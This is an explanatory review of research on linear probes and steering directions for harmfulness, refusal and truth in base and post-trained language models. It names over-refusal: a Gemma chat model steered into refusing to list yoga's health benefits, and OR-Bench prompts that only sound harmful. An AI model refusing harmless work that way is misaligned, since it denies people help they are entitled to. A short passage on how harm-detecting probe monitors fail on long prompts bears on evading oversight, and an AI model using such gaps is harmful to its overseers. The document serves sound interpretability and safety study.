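# Probing base language models for harmfulness, truth and refusal

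## Base models, post-training and linear directions

Probing a base language model means recording its activations, the numbers it computes internally, before it has been trained as an assistant, and testing whether they already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or true statements from false ones. Developers later train the same model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A classifier or vector from the base model may still work after this training, and several groups of researchers have taken this as a sign that safety training builds on structure the base model already had. The strength of this evidence depends on what each study measured.

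### From base model to assistant

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large corpus and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to raise the probability of the actual next token. The result is a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

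A base model is trained only to continue text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a base model is likely to respond to a question with another question, as if continuing a list of exam questions. Asking it whether a request is harmful may therefore reveal little, which is one reason to examine its internal activations.

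Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference optimization often follows, commonly as direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers supply two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Many developers add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers, a verifier or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million SFT examples, 260,000 DPO answer pairs and 105,000 RL prompts for one Olmo 3 assistant with 7 billion parameters.

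Not every developer follows this order. For the largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained five RL versions, each for a different domain, merged their weights and only then ran SFT. Ettinger and colleagues also released models trained with RL directly from the base model. All of these count as post-trained models, as do the chat, instruct and distilled models in the literature (a distilled model learns from another model's outputs). A result about post-training in one lineage may not hold in another.

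The term "base model" has also become less precise. Some developers now add a phase called midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes as typically shorter than pretraining, longer than fine-tuning, and run on more specialized data that often includes text in instruction format. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in their 100-billion-token midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. The K2 Team included records of agents performing tasks, written in its chat format. A probe's success on such a base model does not show that the model learned the concept from ordinary web text. Both teams also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training, so outsiders can compare a model with its earlier versions.

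### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector, called an activation, for every token position. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model has 28 layers and activations of 1,536 numbers, while the largest has 61 layers and activations of 6,144 numbers. A request of twenty tokens therefore produces 560 activations in the smallest model, and a researcher has to choose among them. Most of the studies use activations from the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer adds to.

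The choice of position matters because attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The activation at the first word of a request cannot reflect how the request ends, so researchers read at the last token of the request or after it. In a chat model, the tokens after the request come from the chat template, a fixed wrapping of special tokens that marks where the user's turn stops and the assistant's turn starts. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the model generates its answer from the activation at the last position after the final layer, so information about a text can reach the answer only through the positions that follow the text. The readout is the computation that turns what a model represents into its answer.

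A chat template may be unfamiliar input to a base model. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) could use the Qwen 1.5 template unchanged on the Qwen base model. But the Gemma 2 base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense under the Gemma 2 template, so they had to change the wording. A comparison at "the same position" in a base model and its post-trained model can therefore use slightly different inputs.

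### Directions, probes and steering

An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, a vector along which the concept varies. The simplest way to obtain one is the difference of means. The researcher collects activations h at one layer and one position for inputs of class A and inputs of class B, averages each group and subtracts:

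r = mean(h over class A) − mean(h over class B)

Arditi and colleagues computed this from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every template position after the instruction. Of these vectors, they kept the one that affected refusal most while otherwise changing the model's behavior least.

The vector depends on where in the text the researcher reads the model's activations. Subtracting activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, at the end of the request, gives the harmfulness direction. The refusal direction, which causes refusal when added to the activations, usually comes from the tokens just before the reply. Subtracting activations for false statements from those for true ones gives a truth direction. These names are provisional. Arditi and colleagues concede that their refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and *Preserving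 Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites later work in which refusal involves several directions or a more distributed representation.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a probability from an activation:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·h is the sum of the products of the matching entries of w and h, and b shifts the threshold. Training usually fits w and b to labeled examples. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) instead use the truth direction as w in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*.

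Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Steering changes an activation while the model runs, to see how the output changes:

h becomes h + αr

The number α sets how strongly a direction is added. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the activations of a Gemma chat model, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of many directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them.

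Suppose, in a two-dimensional toy case, that three harmful requests produce the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three harmless requests produce (0, −1), (1, −2) and (2, 0). The means are (5, 2) and (1, −1), so r = (4, 3), which has length 5. The probe uses w = r/5 = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −2.7, which puts the boundary halfway between the two means. The harmless request at (2, 0) scores 1.6 − 2.7 = −1.1, so p = 0.25. The harmful request at (4, 1) scores 3.8 − 2.7 = 1.1, so p = 0.75. Steering the harmless request with α = 0.5 moves it to (4, 1.5) and raises p to 0.80.

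Researchers often report a probe's quality as its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. In the toy case, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. If one of the nine harmful-harmless pairs were in the wrong order, the AUC would be 8/9, or about 0.89.

Now suppose the difference of means in the post-trained model is (3, 4). Its cosine with the base model's (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96, so the old probe should still do well. If the new difference were (3, −4), the cosine would be 0 and the old probe would give both class means the same score. Applying a base model's probe or direction to the post-trained model is called forward transfer, and applying the post-trained model's to the base model is called backward transfer. Unlike in two dimensions, two random vectors with 4,096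 entries typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. A cosine of 0.3 between two directions in a real model can therefore be far above what random vectors would give and still fall well short of a match.

### Learned from scratch or repurposed

Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training creates the direction behind refusal from scratch or repurposes one the base model already contains, a framing that later work took up. They favored repurposing, because the base models they tested already expressed the chat models' refusal direction on harmful prompts. A model could still learn to refuse only in post-training, using a direction that was already there. Zhou and colleagues had proposed a broader idea of the same kind, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA* (2023). Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and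 post-training teaches it mostly format and style.

The word "repurposed" covers three claims, which studies often run together:

- Decodability: a researcher can read the concept from the base model's activations.
- Shared direction: the same vector works in the base model and in the post-trained model, as a probe, for steering, or both.
- Dependence: the post-trained model's safety behavior relies on structure that formed in pretraining.

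Decodability is the weakest of these. An accurate probe shows that activations contain information about a property, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, cautions that this information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later computation. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov's review of the method, quotes the concern that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses, which is one argument for keeping probes linear. Even a linear probe may track something that merely accompanies the concept in the training examples, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that an unsuccessful probe is poor evidence that the information is absent.

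A shared direction is stronger evidence than a separate probe for each model, since a probe from the base model could fail on the post-trained model even where each model encodes the concept well, as with the (3, −4) vector in the toy case. But it still does not show that refusal depends on the direction. For example, a base model trained on French and English should have a direction that separates French requests from English ones, because predicting the next word of a French text requires tracking its language. Post-training should do little to change this direction, because an assistant has to answer French users in French. The base model's probe should therefore transfer to the post-trained model with an AUC near 1, and the two models' language directions should have a high cosine. Yet a model that declines the same requests in both languages does not need this direction to refuse.

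In the toy example, a language probe can transfer perfectly even though steering along the language direction never causes a refusal. Suppose the post-trained model refuses whenever 0.8x + 0.6y exceeds 2.7, and language varies along (−3, 4). Adding the whole language vector to the harmless request at (2, 0) moves it to (−1, 4), but 0.8x + 0.6y stays at 1.6. The language direction is parallel to the refusal boundary, so moving the request any distance along it cannot produce a refusal.

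Refusal is much more likely to depend on harmfulness than on language, but the reason is what harmfulness means. The transfer score adds little evidence, because a harmfulness probe would be expected to transfer whether or not refusal uses the probe's direction. Steering is a better test. Laubrock points out that the angle between a direction and the model's decision boundary determines how strongly a shift along that direction changes the answer. If adding the base model's harmfulness direction to the post-trained model's activations raises the refusal rate, then some later computation responds to that direction. Steering a finished model does not show whether post-training would have built an equivalent direction if pretraining had not supplied one.

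The assistant's refusals can depend on what the model learned in pretraining even if the base model and the assistant share no refusal direction. The base model might already represent harmfulness at the end of the request, and post-training might use that information to write a new vector at the template tokens that triggers refusal. The base model's difference of means at those tokens could then have a cosine near 0 with the new vector, and steering with that difference of means could fail.

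## Probes that detect harmful requests

A direct way to look for harmfulness in a base model is to train one classifier on its activations and another on the chat model's, then compare the two. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* for five model families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon) with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the activation at the last token of each request. These were a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and a neural network with a single hidden layer of 100 units. The harmful requests came from the public collections AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. The researchers generated the harmless ones themselves, 250 with GPT-4 and 250 with Claude 3 Opus.

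Both classifiers scored close to chance on the embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens before any layer has processed them. Their accuracy rose to nearly 80% after the first layer, and to between 95% and close to 100% within a few more. The classifiers did about as well on the base models as on the chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and alignment training only connects these concepts to suitable replies.

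This early result shows only that harmfulness can be decoded from the activations. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model, so they did not test whether a base model and its chat model share a direction. They also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane without using their labels. Harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups in most chat models after eight or nine layers, but they did not separate well in the base models. A classifier trained on labels can find a direction that separates two classes even if the activations vary much more in other ways, so post-training may have made an existing distinction more prominent.

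### Different words, different sources

The main objection to the result is that harmful and harmless prompts use different words. A request for instructions to build a weapon contains words that almost never occur in a question about gardening, so a classifier could separate the two by vocabulary without any concept of harm. The near-chance score on the embeddings does not answer this objection, because the embedding at the last position represents only the last token, which is often a question mark. Attention in the first layer gives that position access to every earlier word, so accuracy should jump there even if the classifier uses only vocabulary.

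The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different sources, the former from public collections and the latter from chatbots, so classifiers could separate them for reasons unrelated to harm. Zhou and colleagues found that the same classifiers could separate even two sets of harmless prompts, one written by GPT-4 and the other by Claude. Accuracy averaged around 95% across layers, although the topics were very similar and a human reader would struggle to tell the two sets apart. Claude's prompts were longer, averaging 14 tokens against 10, but the researchers could not establish whether length explained the result.

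*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports probe AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944 for three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the post-trained models built from them. A classifier that used only word counts from the same prompts scored 0.834 to 0.846. The base models' probes beat this classifier by at least 0.06, but word counts alone were enough to achieve most of the probes' improvement over chance (an AUC of 0.5).

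### Control tasks and text-only baselines

Researchers have two standard checks against overrating a probe, and they guard against different errors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the possibility that a probe does the work itself, by memorizing which label goes with which input. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe has to assign one of 45 tags (noun, adjective and so on) to each word in a sentence. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that a given word had the same meaningless tag wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They then defined

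selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the larger probe could learn random tags nearly as well as real ones, its accuracy was weak evidence about whether ELMo represented parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

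The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on word identity. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version could mislead in the same way, since post-training could change how easily a probe can memorize as well as how well the model represents harm.

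A harmfulness probe assigns one label to a whole prompt, so the control has to change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a version that detects overfitting by assigning random labels to the inputs. Overfitting is a serious risk because a linear boundary in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labeling of 450 prompts perfectly, which makes accuracy on the training prompts uninformative. Zhou and colleagues ran such a control by shuffling their harmless prompts and labeling them arbitrarily. Average accuracy on held-out prompts was close to 50% in most settings and below 68% in all.

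A random-label control cannot detect whether a probe relies on differences in vocabulary. The word "bomb" predicts the real label but not a random one, so a probe that relied entirely on such words would have high selectivity. A text-only baseline checks for this error. It is a classifier trained on the same prompts with no access to the model, usually using counts of words, word pairs or short character sequences. Its score indicates how well wording alone predicts the label, and only the probe's margin above that score can count as evidence that the model computes something more. The baseline also has to be tested on the same prompts as the probe. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), for example, tests whether a word-count classifier and probes for instructions hidden in tool outputs can separate each attack from a clean version of the same text.

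### Where word counts matched the probes

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared harmfulness probes with a text-only baseline and found that the probes usually had little advantage. The linear probes were trained on the last layer of post-trained Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to separate a set of harmful prompts from a set of ordinary ones, such as the everyday instructions in Alpaca. They were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sets. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word or short phrase as independent evidence, scored between 84% and 100% on the same task and usually above 95%.

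Two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so equal scores do not prove that the probes relied on words. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the probes on new data. A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on Alpaca and the harmful set BeaverTailsEval scored 99.5% on data from the same sources, but flagged only 29.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. Probes trained on another set, ForbiddenQuestions, flagged between 0% and 7.5% of HarmBench. Random guessing would flag about half, so a score near zero suggests that some cue systematically misled the probe. One plausible cue is grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could have learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. It would then miss the many HarmBench prompts that are instructions.

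To test for such cues directly, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless of the same form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had flagged nearly all of the original prompts as harmful, and they still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions to break up their phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that contain alarming words.

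The replacement test is less conclusive than it appears. GPT-4o was told to pick harmless words that resembled the originals in sound or spelling, which produced phrases such as "lauder clothes" in place of "launder money". Some test prompts were therefore strange in a way that no training prompt was. The training data also contained no harmless prompts in the style of the harmful collections, so the probes could separate the two classes by style without using content, and they relied on that easier cue.

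The result is therefore much better evidence about how the researchers trained the probes than about what the models represent. When Wang and colleagues asked the post-trained models whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each set, so their computation contained information about harm that the probes had not found.

Wang and colleagues' most useful finding about base models comes from a brief comparison with instruction-tuned ones. They trained probes on both versions of three models, again with Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, and tested them on AdvBench. All six probes were more than 99% accurate on their own data. On AdvBench, accuracy for the base and tuned versions was 33.1% and 34.2% for Gemma 3 4B, 46.7% and 41.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 45.7% and 43.4% for Qwen2.5 14B. They write that the tuned models generalize slightly better, but by their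 own figures this is true only of Gemma. More importantly, the probes had similar accuracy on the base and tuned models even though they failed on both. Zhou and colleagues took this kind of similarity as a sign of concepts learned in pretraining, but it would also appear if both classifiers had relied on the same superficial cue.

### Matched wording and unchanged probes

A better test would use harmful and harmless prompts with similar vocabulary, and would apply the same probe to different models instead of training one for each. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) does both. It covers four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and two models derived from each. One is the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other is a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the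 base model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model DeepSeek-R1.

The training prompts came from XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Most of the unsafe prompts contrast with safe ones but use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two types of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts written to match them. Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. The probe was therefore always tested on a kind of contrast that was not in its training data.

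For each prompt, Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens and trained a linear probe by logistic regression. The models received the prompts as raw text without a chat template, so that a base model and its successors processed the same tokens. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups. To test forward transfer, Tsatsos applied the base model's probe and its activation scaling to the successor unchanged.

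Text-only classifiers did poorly on these prompts, as intended. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.508, about chance, and a classifier based on single words reached 0.679. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. Probes on the base models reached 0.878 to 0.931. They beat the best text-only classifier in all eight groups for all four model families, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average.

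The same probes then worked almost equally well on the successors:

| Base model | AUC on XSTest | Change on distilled model (rotation) | Change on instruction-tuned model (rotation) | AUC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 (34.9°) | −0.006 (33.6°) | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 (35.1°) | +0.017 (24.2°) | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 (31.2°) | +0.027 (17.4°) | 0.702 |
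| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 (30.5°) | +0.006 (17.1°) | 0.840 |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | – | – | 0.640 |

The rotation is the angle between the difference of means for unsafe and safe prompts in the base model and the same difference in the successor. OR-Bench is a second set of prompts, not used to train the probes.

Tsatsos reports similar observed accuracy on XSTest but does not claim equivalence. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval around the change extends to −0.045. The calculated intervals are somewhat too narrow because any two of the eight training sets share six groups, so their results are not independent. The agreement across four families is stronger evidence than any single interval.

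The study leaves out models that developers trained from the base with reinforcement learning alone, because their activations barely differed from the base model's. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos included such checkpoints from a public collection called SimpleRL-Zoo. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's on the same prompts, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. A probe would be expected to work on models this similar to the base, so its success on them is not evidence that probes keep working after reinforcement learning. To interpret a report that a base model's probe transfers, readers also need to know how much post-training changed the activations.

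### Why rotation costs so little

A rotation of 35° sounds large for a classifier that nobody adjusted afterwards. A short calculation shows why it does little damage. Suppose that a probe's scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves, or Gaussian distributions, with the same spread σ, and that their means lie d'σ apart. The quantity d' is then the separation between the classes in units of their spread. If one draws a random score from each class, the difference between the two scores is also Gaussian, with mean d'σ and spread σ√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

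AUC = Φ(d'/√2), and therefore d' = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose the two classes form round clouds in activation space, and post-training rotates the line between their centers by an angle θ without changing the clouds' size or the distance between them. The old probe still measures along the old line. Along that line, the distance between the centers is multiplied by cos θ, but the spread is unchanged because a round cloud has the same spread in every direction. The probe's d' is therefore also multiplied by cos θ.

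Take a probe with an AUC of 0.93. Its d' is √2 × 1.476, or about 2.09. A rotation of 30° has a cosine of 0.866, which leaves a d' of about 1.81. The new AUC is Φ(1.81/√2), or about 0.90. The same calculation for other angles gives:

| Rotation | Share of d' kept | AUC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.77 |
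| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A 35° rotation lowers the probe's AUC only slightly because the cosine falls slowly at small angles, and because a sizable loss of separation lowers AUC by only a few hundredths when it is near its maximum. The rotation is also small compared with the angle of nearly 90° between unrelated directions in a model's activation space.

Tsatsos compared the transferred probe with a new probe trained on the successor and converted both AUCs to d'. On the four distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the new probe's separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it rests on four averages and does not hold consistently for the instruction-tuned models.

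Harmful requests were also slightly easier to separate from harmless ones in the successors than in the base models. In all eight cases, the new probe scored higher on the successor than the base model's probe had scored on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. This suggests another reason the transferred probe barely lost accuracy. Part of the change from base model to successor may lie at right angles to the probe's weights, where it does not affect the probe's output.

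In the earlier toy example, the difference of means is (4, 3) and the probe's weights are (0.8, 0.6). Suppose post-training adds (−1.5, 2) to the difference, so that it becomes (2.5, 5). The addition is perpendicular to the probe's weights, so the class means are still exactly 5 apart along the old probe, as they were in the base model, even though the difference has rotated by about 27°. Along a new probe in the direction (2.5, 5), they would be 5.6 apart. The old probe therefore keeps 89% of the separation now available, which is the cosine of the angle. Post-training that added new information about harm to the old information would produce this pattern.

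A few activation coordinates have very large values, and they dominate the cosine of the angle when it is computed on raw activations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled model, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group Tsatsos held out. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave a stable value of about 0.82. Cosines from studies that scale activations differently are not directly comparable.

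Tsatsos also tested whether safety training rotates the harmfulness direction in particular. Following the idea of control tasks, the test compared it with 38 directions built in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from the possible ways of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three labels were whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it contains a capitalized word after the first, and whether it is longer than the median. Under distillation, the harmfulness direction rotated slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits in three families and slightly less in the fourth, by about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every family.

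So distillation moved the harmfulness direction about as much as it moved arbitrary directions. This makes the result less informative about whether post-training reuses existing structure. It suggests that the successors inherited their general geometry from the base model, including the harmfulness direction, much as an assistant inherits the direction that separates French from English. A probe for whether a prompt begins with "How" would probably transfer as well.

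### Prompts that only sound harmful

XSTest is small and its prompts were constructed in a particular way, so Tsatsos repeated the main comparisons on prompts from other sources. One was OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, the tendency of assistants to decline harmless requests. The test used 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation classified as safe, 655 that it classified as toxic, and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

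The probes transferred well on OR-Bench. Their AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 on the instruction-tuned ones. But the probes were much less accurate to begin with. On the base models they reached 0.669 to 0.840, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.640. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe beat the text-only classifier by only 0.03, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

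Probe scores depend heavily on the harmless prompts used for comparison. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with Alpaca instructions, every probe reached an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998. With harmless prompts that sound harmful, the base Llama probe scored only 0.669, although the weights and toxic prompts were the same. The near-perfect classifiers of 2024 were tested on the easier kind of comparison.

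At the default threshold, an estimated probability of "unsafe" of one half, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sound harmful, and on the distilled models the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The labels come from the benchmark's moderation, so some of the disagreements between probes and labels may be labeling errors.

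On the distilled models, the share of false alarms rises while the AUC hardly moves. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If post-training shifts every activation by the same vector, every score moves by the same amount and the AUC does not change, but many prompts may now fall on the other side of the old threshold. Scores also shift between datasets. Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and it then caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Some of the collapses that Wang and colleagues reported could have this cause, because they measured accuracy at a fixed threshold on sets that contained only harmful prompts. That measure cannot distinguish a probe that no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones from a probe whose threshold is in the wrong place.

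Developers who want to use probes as monitors face the same difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations, but those trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If a probe misses the same content in a longer prompt, its success on short prompts overstates how generally it detects harm.

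Probes for targets other than harmfulness can also transfer. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that probes trained on base models can, in many but not all cases, predict information that the post-trained models decline to state.

### Scores without behavior

Tsatsos did not measure whether any of the models refuse. XSTest labels requests by whether a well-calibrated assistant should decline them, and a probe can predict those labels even in a model that answers every request. The probe's AUC on XSTest differed by less than 0.03 between a base model and its instruction-tuned successor, although the tuning was meant to change how the model responds. Because the AUC barely changed, it cannot explain a change in behavior, which must come from parts of the computation that the probe does not measure.

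The position of the probe adds to the problem, because Tsatsos probed the end of a raw prompt, while researchers usually find the refusal direction at the template tokens before the reply. A probe for harmfulness also does not necessarily track refusal. When Tsatsos passed the study's direction through the output layers of two Qwen families, it produced words such as "anonymous" and "dispose" but no refusal words such as "sorry" or "cannot". This is a small hint that the direction concerns the requests rather than the replies, but Tsatsos gives it no weight because the same method produced unreadable fragments in the other two families.

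Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model differ, so differences between probes from successive stages of training cannot be attributed to the training. The weights of a new probe on a distilled model had a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.77 with those of the base model's probe, but two probes trained on the same model might differ by as much, without any change in how the model represents harm.

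None of these studies used the probe's direction to change what a model does, so they don't show whether an assistant's refusals depend on that direction. The base model's probe could have the same AUC on an assistant whose refusals depend on the inherited direction as on one that refuses through a mechanism formed entirely in post-training.

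## Probes and steering for true and false statements

Unlike the harmfulness studies, research on truth has used the probe's direction to change a model's answers. Most of this work builds on the datasets and probe from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The paper defines truth only as whether a simple factual statement is true or false, which excludes whether a model answers a question correctly, deceives someone, or obeys a request for a wrong answer.

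### Finding a truth direction

Each dataset covers one topic and uses one sentence form. One has statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", another has statements about the meanings of Spanish words, and two more compare numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y"). Other versions add "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or".

Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to read the activations. They gave Llama 2 models a few labeled examples followed by an unlabeled statement, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the model again with one activation swapped for the corresponding one from a prompt that named Toronto instead of Chicago, which made the statement true, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE toward TRUE. The swap affected the answer in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement,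 and at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encoded the word TRUE or FALSE. They chose the end of the statement and collected activations there from statements alone to find the direction.

The mass-mean probe is a linear probe whose weights, θ, are the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. It scores an activation h by θ·h, after subtracting the dataset's average activation from h. For test statements of the same kind as the training statements, the probe uses θ·Σ⁻¹h instead, where the covariance matrix Σ records how the entries of the activations vary together within each class. This correction gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to truth.

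Logistic regression can classify statements as accurately as the difference of means and still find the wrong direction. Suppose a true statement adds (1, 0) to the activation, a false one adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds a varying multiple of (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) cancel the unrelated feature and classify every statement correctly, so logistic regression moves toward them. But truth varies along (1, 0), which the difference of means recovers because the unrelated feature averages out.

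The main test was whether a probe works on topics absent from its training data. On the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. Wording does not seem to explain such results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a word-based classifier on plain and negated statements about cities, and it scores 0.50 on negated translations, where the mass-mean probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the two models. The probes failed when Marks and Tegmark trained them only on "larger than" and tested them on "smaller than", scoring 0.07 on the 13-billion model and 0.55 on the larger one. The word-based classifier scored 0.00 on that test, so the smaller model's probe may have learned little more than which numbers come first.

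A probe might also detect plausible text instead of truth, since language models are trained to predict likely text. For the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This probe did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were improbable, so the truth probes must use something besides plausibility.

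Finally, they added θ to the activations at the end of false statements, subtracted it at the end of true ones, and scored the change in the model's answer. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. For the 13-billion-parameter model and probes trained on plain and negated city statements, the mass-mean direction scored 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although both probes classified the test statements about equally well. A direction's accuracy as a probe is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affects the answer. The plausibility direction scored 0.70 and 0.54. All these test statements were plain translations, where truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95, so the steering results distinguish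 truth from plausibility less well than the probing results do.

### Why negation broke early probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann then found that it failed on the same statements with "not" inserted. Marks and Tegmark showed that training on both kinds helps, but did not establish whether a model has one general truth direction or separate ones for each kind of statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement about topic i as

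a = μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and negation reverses it.

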